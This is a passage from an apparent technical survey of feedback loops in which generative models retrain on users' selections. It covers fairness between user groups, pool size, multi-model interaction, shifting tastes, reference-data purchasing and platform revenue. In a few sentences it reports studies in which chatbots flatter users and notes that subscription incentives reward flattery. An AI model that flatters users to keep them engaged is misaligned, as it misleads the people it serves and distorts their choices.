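F therefore rises in every round that changes the model. It has no lower peak where the loop could get stuck, because the logarithm of an average is a concave function of the shares. *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations*, a 2026 paper that applies Cover's algorithm to topic models, gives the conditions: every stock must start with a positive share, and the best portfolio is unique if the returns vary in enough independent ways. In *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, Chu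 and Li (2026) report that the shortfall from the maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, and note that the best portfolio can leave out some stocks, as the loop does with C.

If the random variation in users' choices reflects passing wishes, a member of group i who picks from a large pool can expect a value of log Mᵢ plus a constant that depends on the size of the pool. In that case, the loop maximises the average value that users get from choosing. F is 1.52 for the final mix and 1.40 for A alone. For users who see only one picture, A alone is worth more (1.40) than the mix (1.21 on average). The case for the mix is also weaker if the variation in choices consists of mistakes.

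### How fair is the outcome?

In economics, *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) recommends the same rule for dividing a community's pooled donations among projects. The rule picks the division that maximises the product of everyone's utilities, with each donor weighted by the size of their contribution. Maximising F does the same with M₁ and M₂ as the utilities. The paper also describes a procedure in which donors repeatedly redistribute their contributions in proportion to the benefit they got from each project, and cites Cover's result to show that it converges. The groups' picks change from round to round in the same way.

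Their fairness results therefore carry over to very large pools. One is that no group could make all its members better off with only its proportional share of the budget. In the example, if group 2 controlled 30% of the output, filled it with B and got nothing from the rest, M₂ would be 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22, which is less than the 2.52 it gets from the loop. Another result guarantees that a group's share of the budget goes to projects it values, if it gets no benefit at all from the other projects. This guarantee does not help a small minority here because exp r is always positive, so even a disliked picture counts as having some value. That is why there can be a threshold of 11.9% even though the rule is known for proportional representation.

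Brandl and colleagues also show the rule's main weakness. People can gain by pretending to dislike popular projects, since the rule then counts them as badly served. If members of group 2 never picked A, B's share would rise from 24% to 35%. If members of group 1 never picked B, B's share would fall to 19%. A's shares in these two cases, 65% and 81%, are exactly the leakage bounds. A group can gain by exaggerating, but it cannot take over the output as it could when the owner's and the public's rewards were added together. Group 2 would gain nothing more by pretending to love B even more, because the loop divides each group's reactions by that group's average.

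### Small pools remove most of the protection

All these results are for very large pools, but real grids are small. Suppose a model already makes almost only A. In a pool of K, an occasional B competes with K − 1 copies of A. Group 1's choices multiply B's share by K/[1 + (K − 1) · e²], and group 2's multiply it by K · e²/(e² + K − 1). B can grow only if the average of these two factors, weighted by group size, is more than 1.

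| Pool size K | Smallest group 2 for which B can recover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 13% |
| Very large | 11.9% |

When users choose between pairs, no minority is large enough to stop A from taking over, because A wins most of its comparisons with both B and C. The curation weight is twice the average probability of winning a comparison, so it depends only on the pooled win rates and not on whether the same people keep choosing B.

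With Midjourney's grid of four, a group of 30% is slightly too small to keep B from disappearing. The decline is very slow, though. Once B is rare, it takes about 27 rounds to lose half its share. If users were split 65 to 35, both kinds would survive. Larger grids therefore help minorities as well as speeding up selection, an advantage that the single-reward theory could not show. Zhao, Fu and Pham note that their analysis also applies to each prompt separately. The same is true here, so what matters is a group's share of the people who typed a given prompt, and a small group with its own subjects may be the majority for those prompts.

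### What happened in the experiments

Falahati and colleagues repeated Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with two favoured image classes instead of one. Over 25 rounds, each selection used one of two rewards, picked at random. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class, 0.69 for an even split between two classes and 2.30 for an even split among all ten. The last column shows what a mixture exactly proportional to the selections would give.

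| Share of selections by the smaller group | Measured entropy | Entropy of a proportional mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.032 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.036 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.098 | 0.69 |

At 70/30, the outputs had almost no more variety than with a single preference. This contradicts the large-pool theory, which predicts a substantial share for the smaller group if the reward gap is large. Very small pools could explain the result. If each group always picks its favourite when it is available, a group needs more than 1/K of the selections to keep a rare favourite from disappearing, where K is the pool size. For pools of three, that is 33%. But for pools of 16, the smallest size in the researchers' separate test of pool sizes, 30% would be more than enough. In that case, the more likely cause is that the network copied the rarer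 class badly from the 2,500 images selected in each round, an error the theory doesn't include.

The balanced results do not match the predicted limit either. At 50/50, the entropy was above 0.69, the most that two classes can produce, so the outputs must still have included other classes, or the classifier must have mislabelled some of them. With five favoured classes, the entropy was 1.69, slightly more than five classes alone could produce. These runs show that balanced selection slows the loss of variety over 25 rounds, but not that the loop has settled.

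A more realistic test replaced the favoured classes with three reward models for images: PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor. The researchers measured how far the generated images as a whole were from real ones, using a standard score where lower is better. The final score was between 60 and 72 when a single model did all the selecting, between 52 and 58 when two models took turns at random, and near 44 with all three. The reward models were not designed to favour separate classes, so this result is better evidence that mixed selection helps in practice.

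The tests on text are less conclusive. In one, Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds on outputs chosen for their length, using two target word counts that were equally likely to apply. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were farther apart. For very large pools, however, the theory predicts an even split between the two targets, and so an entropy of 0.69, regardless of the distance between them. The increase in variety with distance therefore probably reflects how the model spread its outputs as it moved toward that split.

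In the other, they retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness or safety. Selecting for only one made the other worse, while a random mixture of the two kept both at competitive levels. The mixture also preserved more variety in wording, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when selecting for only one.

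The clearest agreement with the theory comes from a test with points in a plane. Each of two equal groups wanted points near its own centre, and the reward fell with the square of the distance. Two clusters survived when the centres were far apart, but the points merged in the middle when the centres were less than about 2 apart. In the large-pool equation, the change comes at √2, about 1.4, if the choice rule uses the rewards unscaled. If every point is at the midpoint and the centres are a distance D apart, a new point a distance s toward one centre has the multiplier exp(−s²) · [exp(Ds) + exp(−Ds)]/2. For small s this is about 1 + (D²/2 − 1) · s², so points can spread outward only if D is more than √2.

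### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues proved that no procedure in which the owner and the public select in a fixed order can satisfy equal influence, Pareto optimality and uniqueness together. A broader companion theorem states that when the two sides have different favourites, no repeated curation by the Bradley–Terry rule can at once keep some of each side's own favourites, treat both sides alike, and reach the same result from every starting mix that contains all outputs. The researchers call such trade-offs "mathematical necessities" and argue that they extend beyond their model.

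The two-group loop is a counterexample to the wider claim. Suppose the owner has group 1's rewards from the A, B and C example, the public has group 2's, and each makes half of the selections at random from very large pools. The loop ends with A and B at 50% each, so both favourites survive. Swapping the two reward functions leaves F unchanged, so the procedure treats both sides alike. Since F has only one maximum here, every starting mix that contains all three kinds leads to the same result. This calculation is also not from either paper.

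The theorem therefore holds at most for selection in turn, the procedure the paper defines before stating it. When every output has to pass both selections, the sides' preferences multiply, which puts a favourite of only one side at a disadvantage in every round. This disadvantage does not arise if either side's approval is enough, so the conflict between diversity and equal influence comes from the procedure, and a platform could choose a different one.

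Random selection does not always satisfy all three conditions. If C is worth 1.5 to both sides, an equal lottery ends with C alone, and neither side keeps its own favourite. In the original example, with pairs instead of large pools, the two sides' selections cancel out exactly, so the starting mix never changes and the third condition fails.

Pareto optimality can fail too, depending on how one measures benefit. If C is worth 1.4 to both sides, the loop still ends with half A and half B, which gives each side an average reward of 1. A model that made only C would give both 1.4. Measured by the average of exp r, however, the mix is better for both, with 4.19 against 4.06. The gap matters most on a service that shows one answer at a time, because its users never get to choose between A and B.

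## 2026: models that feed one another and users whose tastes move

All the retraining loops so far had one model, which learned only from its own output, and users whose tastes never changed. Neither assumption holds for real services. The pictures that Midjourney's users enlarged went into JourneyDB and from there into other developers' models, and people who see generated pictures every day may come to like different ones. In 2026, researchers at Ohio State University dropped these assumptions in separate papers. They found that more selection by a model's own users can make it serve them worse, and that users can end up wanting whatever the model happened to produce.

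### Two models with different users

*When and How Human Curation Backfires*, by Zhang, Wei and Zhang (May 2026), analyses two models, each with its own users. In every round, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected generated data and users' picks, and a fixed fraction of the generated material comes from the other model. The models can do different jobs; for example, one might write captions for pictures while the other draws pictures from captions.

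The pair settles only if neither model reacts too strongly to changes in the training data. Let s be a model's sensitivity: if the two current models change by some distance, the best model for the next training set changes by at most s times that distance. The paper's convergence condition has three parts, but written with s₁ and s₂ for the two models it reduces to

3s₁ + s₂ < 1 and s₁ + 3s₂ < 1

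The pair then approaches a single end state, whichever model the developers update first. If both models are equally sensitive, each s must be below 1/4. If the developers always update both at once, s₁ + s₂ < 1 is enough. Real data does not react to the models, so adding more of it lowers s, and enough of it guarantees convergence. The proof assumes that each model's training has one well-defined optimum. This is not true of large neural networks, so a developer could not use the condition to calculate a safe amount of real data.

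### When more picks backfire

Suppose the pair has settled, and the developers of model 1 add more picks to its training data. Let u be the direction in which the extra picks push model 1. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions of change that would most improve each model's average reward for its own users. If picks make up a share h of model 1's data, then the reward changes, per unit increase in h, by

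self-influence = g₁ · (S₁u) / (1 − h)

cross-influence = g₂ · (S₂Cu) / (1 − h)

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The matrix C turns a push on model 1 into a push on model 2. S₁ and S₂ turn a push into the final change, once the models have finished adjusting to each other. Self-influence is the effect on model 1's users, and cross-influence is the effect on model 2's users.

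If a single model's picks push it straight toward what its users want, more picks help. With two models, more picks may not help, because some of the added picks come from the other model and reflect its users' tastes, which can make u point the wrong way. Even when u points the right way, the models' reactions to each other can reverse the push.

The paper illustrates this second failure with a captioning model and an image model, but that example never settles. Each time a change passes through both models, part of it grows by a factor of 1.64, so a formula for the end state does not apply. A milder example does settle. Suppose that users of a captioning model want clarity and do not care about length, and that extra picks add 1 point of clarity and 3 points of length. The captions then influence the image model, whose pictures influence the captioning model. Through this exchange, each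 point of length costs half a point of clarity, and each point of clarity adds half a point of length. The pair settles where

clarity = 1 − 0.5 × length

length = 3 + 0.5 × clarity

The solution is a length of 2.8 and a clarity of −0.4. Users picked clearer captions, and the captions became less clear.

Such a reversal needs strong feedback. In linear examples like this one, if a change keeps at most a fraction k of its size after passing through both models, the exchange can turn a push by at most the angle whose sine is k. Here k is 0.5, so the angle is 30°. Under the paper's convergence condition, k is below 1/16 and the angle is below 4°, so picks could backfire only if they pointed at least 86° away from what users want, which would make them almost unrelated to users' wishes. The reversal also needs feedback in both directions. If Midjourney learned nothing from the models trained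 on JourneyDB, the exchange could not turn its users' picks against them, though those picks could still harm the other models' users.

### Warm pictures and cool pictures

The main experiment produced a reversal by mixing picks that reflected opposed tastes. The researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10 and used formulas in place of users, one rewarding warm colours and the other cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half real and half picks. The researchers then added 2,000 picks to the warm model's training images, which raised the share of picks from 50% to 60%, and compared the results after 54 rounds.

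Extra picks from the cool model raised the warm model's reward when they made up at most 30% of its picks. In a setting with a larger share, they lowered the warm model's reward and raised the cool model's. The researchers explain that the extra picks increasingly pushed the warm model in the wrong direction. When each model took most of its picks from the other, the colours swung between warm and cool before settling near those of real photographs, so neither model did well by its own standard.

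The researchers simulated a pair of models with 24 parameters each to look for a reversal caused by the models' reactions. When the exchange between the models was strong, extra picks for one model lowered the reward of the other model's users, even though the push that reached the other model pointed broadly toward what those users wanted. The extra picks still raised the reward of the first model's own users at both exchange strengths where the researchers tracked rewards. The experiments therefore support the claim that picks can backfire, but they show this happening to a model's own users only when many of the picks came from elsewhere.

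Developers who test a model only on its intended task could also overlook the influence of another model. In a test with two small language models, one summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but its scores on the other's kind of input improved.

### Many models growing alike

An earlier remedy for disagreement was to give each group of users its own model. If those models train on one another's output, they lose some of their differences. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculated how much for any number of models. Their theory leaves out users' picks. It compares the average features of each model's output, and measures diversity by the variance of those averages across models. If the links are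 symmetrical and every model reproduces its training mixture exactly, then

diversity of the models ≤ diversity of their real data / (1 + λμ)²

Here λ is the ratio of generated to real data, so the reference share α is 1/(1 + λ), and μ measures how well connected the network is. If every model draws equally on all the models, μ is 1 and the right side becomes α² times the diversity of the real data. In that case, a quarter of the diversity remains when half the data is real, and 1% remains when a tenth is real.

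Partly separating the models preserves more of the differences between them. Suppose they form two equal camps, and each model takes 90% of its generated data from its own camp and 10% from the other, drawn evenly from the models in each. Then μ is 0.2, and if half the training data is real, the camps keep 69% of the variance between them. The variance within each camp still shrinks to a quarter.

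The researchers tested this with four image generators, three of which had real pictures of only two or three CIFAR-10 classes. The models became more alike when they used more generated data and when there were more links between them. Models trained in isolation were an exception, but the researchers attribute their diversity to instability rather than meaningful differences. Services with separate audiences might stay different because their users select different pictures, but this theory cannot show that effect.

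### Tastes that follow the output

Wei and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on co-evolving preferences, return to a single model and let its users' tastes move. They describe each output by a list of features f(x), such as how much a picture looks like an airplane or a cat, and users' shared taste by a matching list of weights w. The reward in round t is the inner product

rₜ(x) = wₜ · f(x)

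They scale the features to length 1 and keep w no longer than 1, so rewards lie between −1 and 1. Users pick by the Luce rule with choice sharpness τ, and the model retrains on the picks as before. Then tastes move a fraction b of the way toward the new model's average output:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − b) · wₜ + b · (average of f(x) over the new model's output)

In Jiang and colleagues' recommender model, clicks strengthened a user's interest. Here, seeing something often is enough to strengthen interest in it, even if the user never picks it.

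Suppose, for example, that 80% of a model's outputs are A, with features (1, 0), and 20% are B, with features (0, 1). Users start with w = (0.45, 0.55), so they slightly prefer B, and with τ = 5 they choose it over A 62% of the time. Pools are very large, there is no reference data, and b is 0.1.

| Rounds completed | Share of A, fixed tastes | Share of A, moving tastes | Chance of choosing A over B, moving tastes |
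|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 44% |
| 3 | 47% | 64% | 52% |
| 5 | 25% | 71% | 61% |
| 8 | 7% | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 99.8% | 88% |

With fixed tastes, the users' favourite takes over, as in the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues. With moving tastes, A's share falls at first, but users still see so much of A that they prefer it by the third round. From then on, their picks increase A's share, and the larger share strengthens their taste for it. The outcome depends on how quickly tastes move, and B would win if b were 0.05.

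Without reference data, any single output can be an end state. Once the model makes only x and users' tastes have moved to f(x), every picture it makes has the highest possible reward, so nothing changes. Wei and colleagues proved that the system converges to an output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes. The share of all other outputs then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

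The proof requires a large lead. In the example, A or B would have to make up more than 87.5% of the output, with tastes already close to matching. The table shows that a smaller lead can be enough, even against users' initial wishes. Lock-in on one output can fail if another has exactly the same features, because users like both equally and any mixture of the two can persist.

### How much reference data prevents lock-in

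With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same end state from any starting point. Wei and colleagues proved this under the condition

(1 − α) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p limits how strongly the picks react to a change in the model's output, and L_w how strongly they react to a change in tastes. Their values are

L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ)

At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109. If tastes were fixed, only L_p would matter, and the reference share α would have to exceed 99.3%. With moving tastes, α would have to exceed 99.7%. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the condition allows only about one generated picture in 11 billion. A training round on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 pictures.

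Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case figures. For small pools, a tighter calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a far more practical condition. By the argument that Zhao, Fu and Pham used for fixed tastes, K can replace L_p. If tastes change by a distance c, no reward changes by more than c, and the Luce rule then changes at most a fraction τc/2 of the picks. So τ/2 can replace L_w. The rest of the proof stays the same, and the condition becomes

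α > 1 − 1/(K + τ)

For a grid of four, α must exceed 80% at τ = 1 and 89% at τ = 5, whereas 75% was enough with fixed tastes. Moving tastes therefore require more reference data, but not an absurd amount. The experiments used very large pools, for which the formula gives no useful guarantee.

In those experiments, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, using a classifier's outputs as features. Without reference data, users who initially wanted airplanes drove the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95%, and users who initially wanted cats drove the output toward cats. With α = 0.9, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases, and with α = 0.5, airplanes levelled off at around half. Preventing collapse therefore took much less reference data than the proof requires.

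However, tastes barely moved in these runs. The researchers set b to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the airplane lovers and the cat lovers were still about 82% as far apart as at the start. The two groups' similar outputs at α = 0.9 show that plentiful real data outweighs users' picks, but not that their tastes were reaching a common end state. Getting 95% of the way there would take about 300 rounds. The runs without reference data also do not show that changing tastes cause lock-in, because fixed preferences for airplanes or cats would have produced the same collapse. A direct test would start with the same tastes and vary only the initial output.

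The interaction is clearer in one run with b = 0.3, where users started out preferring airplanes. At first they became less particular, because the model was still making all ten classes. This weakened selection, but airplanes kept becoming more common, which eventually restored the users' original taste.

### The cheapest reference data

A platform that wants to keep certain kinds of output can choose which reference data to buy. Given a minimum share for each protected kind and a price for each kind of real example, Wei and colleagues' algorithm finds the cheapest reference-data mixture and α that satisfy a worst-case version of those minimums.

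When each kind has its own feature, the method uses the minimum share that reference data guarantees. Kind i makes up at least α · p_ref(i) of each round's training data, as it does when tastes are fixed. To guarantee kind i a share of 8%, the platform needs α · p_ref(i) ≥ 0.08. For a given α, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and the algorithm tries 50 values of α. If the model copies its training data exactly, the minimum holds in every round, even when the stricter condition for a single end state is not met.

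On CIFAR-10, the researchers required at least 8% each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They priced each picture of these at 25 to 30 units, and each picture of an airplane or automobile at 1 unit. Users initially wanted airplanes.

| Reference data | Reference share α | Cost per round | Lowest protected share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 0.50 | 41,000 | 5.9% |
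| All ten classes equally | 0.80 | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 0.33 | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen data met the target for a third less than the equal mixture did at α = 0.8, but the equal mixture overshot the target, so this comparison overstates the saving. Interpolating between the equal mixture's two results suggests that α of about 0.67 would have been enough, at a cost of about 54,600, which makes the saving closer to a fifth. Most of the saving comes from not buying pictures from unprotected classes. The choice of α matters little, since the platform has to buy the same number of protected pictures anyway. The algorithm's cost would have been only 5% higher at α = 0.8.

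The guarantee covers only the classes on the protected list. The chosen mixture was 97% protected classes and 3% automobiles, with no birds, cats, deer or dogs. The method would keep airplanes in the output for the users who love them, but nothing in it would keep those four classes.

The method was less successful on AG News, a set of news texts on four topics. The researchers wanted at least 15% of GPT-2's output to be world news. Even with an equal mixture of reference data, the model produced far less world news than its training data contained, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40%. With α = 0.9, the algorithm then chose reference data that was 44% world news, but world news made up only 14.0% of the output. The equal mixture produced 12% and cost a quarter less. A platform could correct such errors by measuring the output and adjusting the mixture, but it could then no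 longer rely on a calculation made in advance.

### Do people's tastes actually move?

Wei and colleagues base their assumption on studies of writing. They cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their opinions on the topic. They also cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made people's creative work less diverse as a whole but did not measure whether their opinions changed.

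In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. Those who took no side in their essays may also still have held a view. Heavy users were more likely to say that the text was less creative and not in their own voice, which suggests that their tastes had not yet shifted to match the model's writing.

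Abdulhai and colleagues also had three language models revise 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and in much the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. This shows that generated text can make writing more uniform without changing anyone's mind. If developers use such essays as human reference data, they bring the models' habits back into training through outside data.

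*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for larger-scale effects in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The range of concepts in the conversations narrowed when new model versions came out, which the paper treats as partial support for a feedback loop between models and users. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the timing alone cannot show that anyone's views changed.

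In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot. Of these studies, it comes closest to showing a taste that grows with exposure. None of them gives a value for b, and in the example above, changing b from 0.05 to 0.1 changed which picture won.

It is also uncertain which way tastes drift. Wei and colleagues suggest variants in which tastes move more slowly or respond less to large differences, but always toward the output. People who tire of a style they see everywhere would move away from it, and their picks would then favour variety.

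### Whose preferences count?

If the loop changes what users want, "aligned with users" no longer has a single meaning. In the example of A and B, users' tastes moved from (0.45, 0.55) to about (0.70, 0.30) in ten rounds. The average reward of each possible output depends on which tastes one uses:

| | Starting mix | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by initial tastes | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
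| Judged by tastes after ten rounds | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The loop moved the output from the starting mix to nearly all A, which left users slightly worse off by their initial tastes but better off by their later ones.

Judging by final preferences respects what people want now, and a platform that looks only at current choices applies no other standard. But this standard doesn't distinguish a good end state from a bad one. Every locked-in output gets the highest possible score because users have come to want exactly that. A platform would also get credit for changing people's tastes to suit whatever was cheapest to produce. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what is available.

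Judging outcomes by users' initial preferences avoids this problem because the loop cannot influence those preferences. But it treats every later change as a loss, including changes people value. Someone who learns to enjoy abstract painting by seeing a lot of it has not been harmed. Many users also have no untouched starting point, since earlier recommender systems and models have already shaped their tastes.

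A third standard is which preferences people would endorse if they understood how their tastes had changed and knew the alternatives. Under this standard, the taste for abstract painting can count as a real preference, while a taste that people regret acquiring does not. The standard resembles the reflective side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it best fits the purpose of serving users. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what people would endorse under those conditions, and exposure to the model may have shaped how they reflect. At a minimum, people need to have seen the alternatives recently enough to compare them, which is no longer possible once the loop has removed B.

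The choice of standard matters even more when users disagree. Wei and colleagues suggest extending their model to several groups with different tastes, but do not settle whether those tastes would stay different. If all groups see the same output and adapt at the same rate, the model's equation moves each group toward the same average. The difference between any two groups is then multiplied by 1 − b every round, whatever the output is. With b = 0.1, about a third of the difference remains after ten rounds. A minority's favourite could then disappear without leaving anyone dissatisfied, because the minority would have stopped wanting it. The minority's recorded choices would look the same as if the platform had always served it well.

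Separate models for each group would avoid this convergence, but they could also increase the differences between groups. Reference data can preserve every group's favourites if someone puts them on the protected list. Wei and colleagues point out that their method does not determine what belongs on that list, and that a platform could use the method to filter content out. They ask for the selection to be transparent, which would at least let users see which of their possible tastes the platform chose to preserve.

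## 2026: revenue, generated feeds and the price of outside data

A platform that decides which tastes to preserve also has to earn money, and its income depends only indirectly on what users value. Advertisers pay for attention, and subscribers pay the same price whether they are delighted or just content. The platform also has to pay for the computing time used by every generated answer or video. The owner's reward in the two-selector model therefore includes revenue and costs.

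*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms ranks videos. The platform predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether they will like or share it, then combines these predictions using weights that reflect its business goals. Its income from advertising, virtual gifts and sales depends heavily on how much people use the app.

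### Advertising or subscription

An AI answer service can put advertisements in its free answers, or it can leave them out in the hope that more users will subscribe. OpenAI and Google have brought advertising into their AI products, while Anthropic has stayed free of it, as Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. Their model treats the decision as a separate choice at each query:

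1. The service answers with an ad or without one.
2. The user either uses the answer or goes elsewhere. The probability follows the Bradley–Terry rule, with the alternative as the second option.
3. Using an ad-free answer adds to the user's good experience with the service. Using an answer with an ad adds to their exposure to ads.
4. A user with enough good experience subscribes. Other users may leave for good, which is more likely after many ads and less likely after good experiences.

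Both kinds of answer cost the same to compute, so the service earns most by showing an ad whenever

P(use) · R ≥ d · (F_free − F_ad)

Here P(use) is the probability that the user uses an answer with an ad, and R is what the ad earns if they do. F_free and F_ad are the expected later income after each kind of answer, and d is the weight the service gives to income one query later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber brings in 10 cents per query after costs and that d is 0.95, which makes a subscriber worth $2. Free users use 80% of their answers, and 10% of them leave after each query. Free answers cost nothing, and ads drive nobody away. Showing an ad then only delays the user's subscription by one query, which costs the service 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of what that user is worth. A user who needs one more ad-free answer before subscribing is worth $1.83, so an ad is worthwhile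 only if it earns at least 33 cents when the answer is used. A user who needs ten more is worth 32 cents, so an ad needs to earn only 6 cents, and ads therefore go mainly to people who are far from subscribing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the service shows fewer ads to users who are more sensitive to them, and more ads on queries that earn more. In their simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads on every answer brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscriptions. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for these losses.

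The paper describes the effect of ads on subscription in two opposite ways. In the main model, seeing more ads lowers the amount of good experience people need before they subscribe. In an appendix variant, ads make people less likely to subscribe. The difference matters to users because in the main model a service can gain subscribers by making its free answers more annoying. The simulations cannot establish which version is right, since they use assumed behaviour.

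An appendix also asks when the most profitable choice is best for the service and its users together. Let U be the most that one free answer can benefit or harm a user, and let e be the larger of U and the corresponding limit for a subscriber. Revenue and welfare are certain to recommend the same choice if one option's advantage in income exceeds

2U + 2d · e / (1 − d)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that revenue and welfare can conflict only when the service is close to indifferent. But if d is 0.95 and e equals U, the limit for "close" is 40 times U. For answers worth up to 5 cents to a user, that is $2, as much as a whole subscriber is worth in the example. The delays in the example cost the service less than that, 27 cents and 5 cents, so the guarantee does not cover them. Revenue and welfare may still align in most cases, but the theorem does not show that they do.

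Subscriptions do not remove the conflict either. If people prefer to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, as Cheng and colleagues found, a company that depends on subscriptions also has a reason to make its chatbot flatter users.

### Competition between providers

A service that treats users badly may lose them to a rival if they can easily switch. In the advertising model, stronger competition leads the service to show fewer ads. However, Zhang and colleagues reach this result partly by assuming that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers does not shrink as rivals improve. That advantage might shrink, because users with good alternatives are less likely to stay until they subscribe.

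*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition under which competition helps. A user must choose an action a whose value depends on facts y that the user does not fully know. Several AI providers, each with its own aims, have relevant information. Each provider first commits to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a fixed model. The user then talks to the models and chooses an action based on those conversations.

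Let u(a, y) be the user's utility and Uᵢ(a, y) that of provider i. The condition is that some mixture of the k providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The weights w are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, c is any constant, and ε is the permitted error. No single provider has to share the user's aims, as long as the providers' biases cancel out.

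One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, and each values a treatment at the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the treatment uses its own drug. Whichever company's drug the doctor prescribes, the average of the three utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. Adding c = −0.1 to that average gives exactly the patient's benefit, so the error is zero.

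Collina and colleagues prove three results about equilibria, where no provider could gain by changing its model alone:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, the user does as well with the competing providers.
- A user who reports their beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness does nearly as well as with an aligned model, if such a model could teach them roughly what each action is worth.
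- A user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one also does nearly as well, whatever information each side has.

The third result holds because any provider could have offered the model that is best for the user, and the user would have picked it. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so each already does at least as well as it would with that model. The user's utility is close to a weighted sum of the providers' utilities, so the user must also do about as well as with the best model, to within 2ε.

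Competition does not cancel a bias that all providers share. If the best treatment may be no drug, the companies' average adds 0.1 to the value of every drug and nothing to the value of going without. Adding the constant −0.05 then leaves the value of each drug 0.05 too high and the value of going without 0.05 too low, so the patient could lose up to 0.1. Similarly, if all AI services earn more when people stay longer, there may be no mixture of their aims that comes close to the aims of a user who wants to finish quickly.

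The third result also requires users to judge the models by their real utility. Competition rewards flattery if users instead pick the most flattering model, as more than half did in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixtures exist. In one test, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for a person and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers had the prompt reworded 100 times, and the best mixture of the resulting judgements came much closer to the original than any single one did. On a wide range of survey questions, mixtures of language models' answers also matched real people's answers better than individual models' answers did. Mixing helps when errors differ, as they are likely to among rewordings of one prompt, but a few companies with similar sources of income may err in similar directions.

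### Paying for human work

Reference data limits how far the loop can drift, but somebody has to make it. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that the supply may shrink because buyers and platforms stop checking who made a work. Checking is worthwhile only if

(how reliably it works) × (how much more human work is worth) ≥ its cost

If nobody checks whether works are human or generated, both kinds earn the same average reward. Suppose a human work is worth 10, a generated one is worth 4, and making a work by hand costs 7. When half of the works are human, the average reward is 7. If the human share falls below half, people can no longer cover their costs. Some stop making works, which lowers the average reward and drives out more people. Cao notes that YouTube requires labels on realistic AI-generated videos, but says the labels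 do not limit a video's audience or earnings.

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a payment that does not depend on identifying generated work. In his model, creators can make an item of their own kind by hand, at a cost, or have a generator produce a random item for free. In the paper's examples, an item then earns its creator

creator's share of revenue × √(demand for its kind / supply of its kind)

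When the generator produces too few items of some kind, the existing ones earn more. The platform pays a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue passes a threshold, so the bonus goes to works that are scarce relative to demand, including generated ones.

In the simplest example, demand is split equally between two kinds of item, but the second kind makes up only 10% of the generator's output. The creator's share of revenue and the cost of making an item by hand are both 0.15. The figures in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

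| | No bonus | Most profitable bonus (about 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of the second kind, relative to demand | 28% | 56% |
| Share of all items made by hand | 5% | 20% |
| Platform's profit | 0.783 | 0.803 |

If a later generator trained on all these items equally, the bonus would raise the reference share α from about 0.05 to 0.20. The extra human work is also the kind that the generator neglects. The platform can get this work without a list of protected classes, which the algorithm that buys reference data requires.

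If the generator improves so that 20% of its output is of the second kind, the platform earns most by paying nothing, and every creator uses the generator. Demand for the second kind is still two and a half times supply, and the next generator would have no new human work to learn from.
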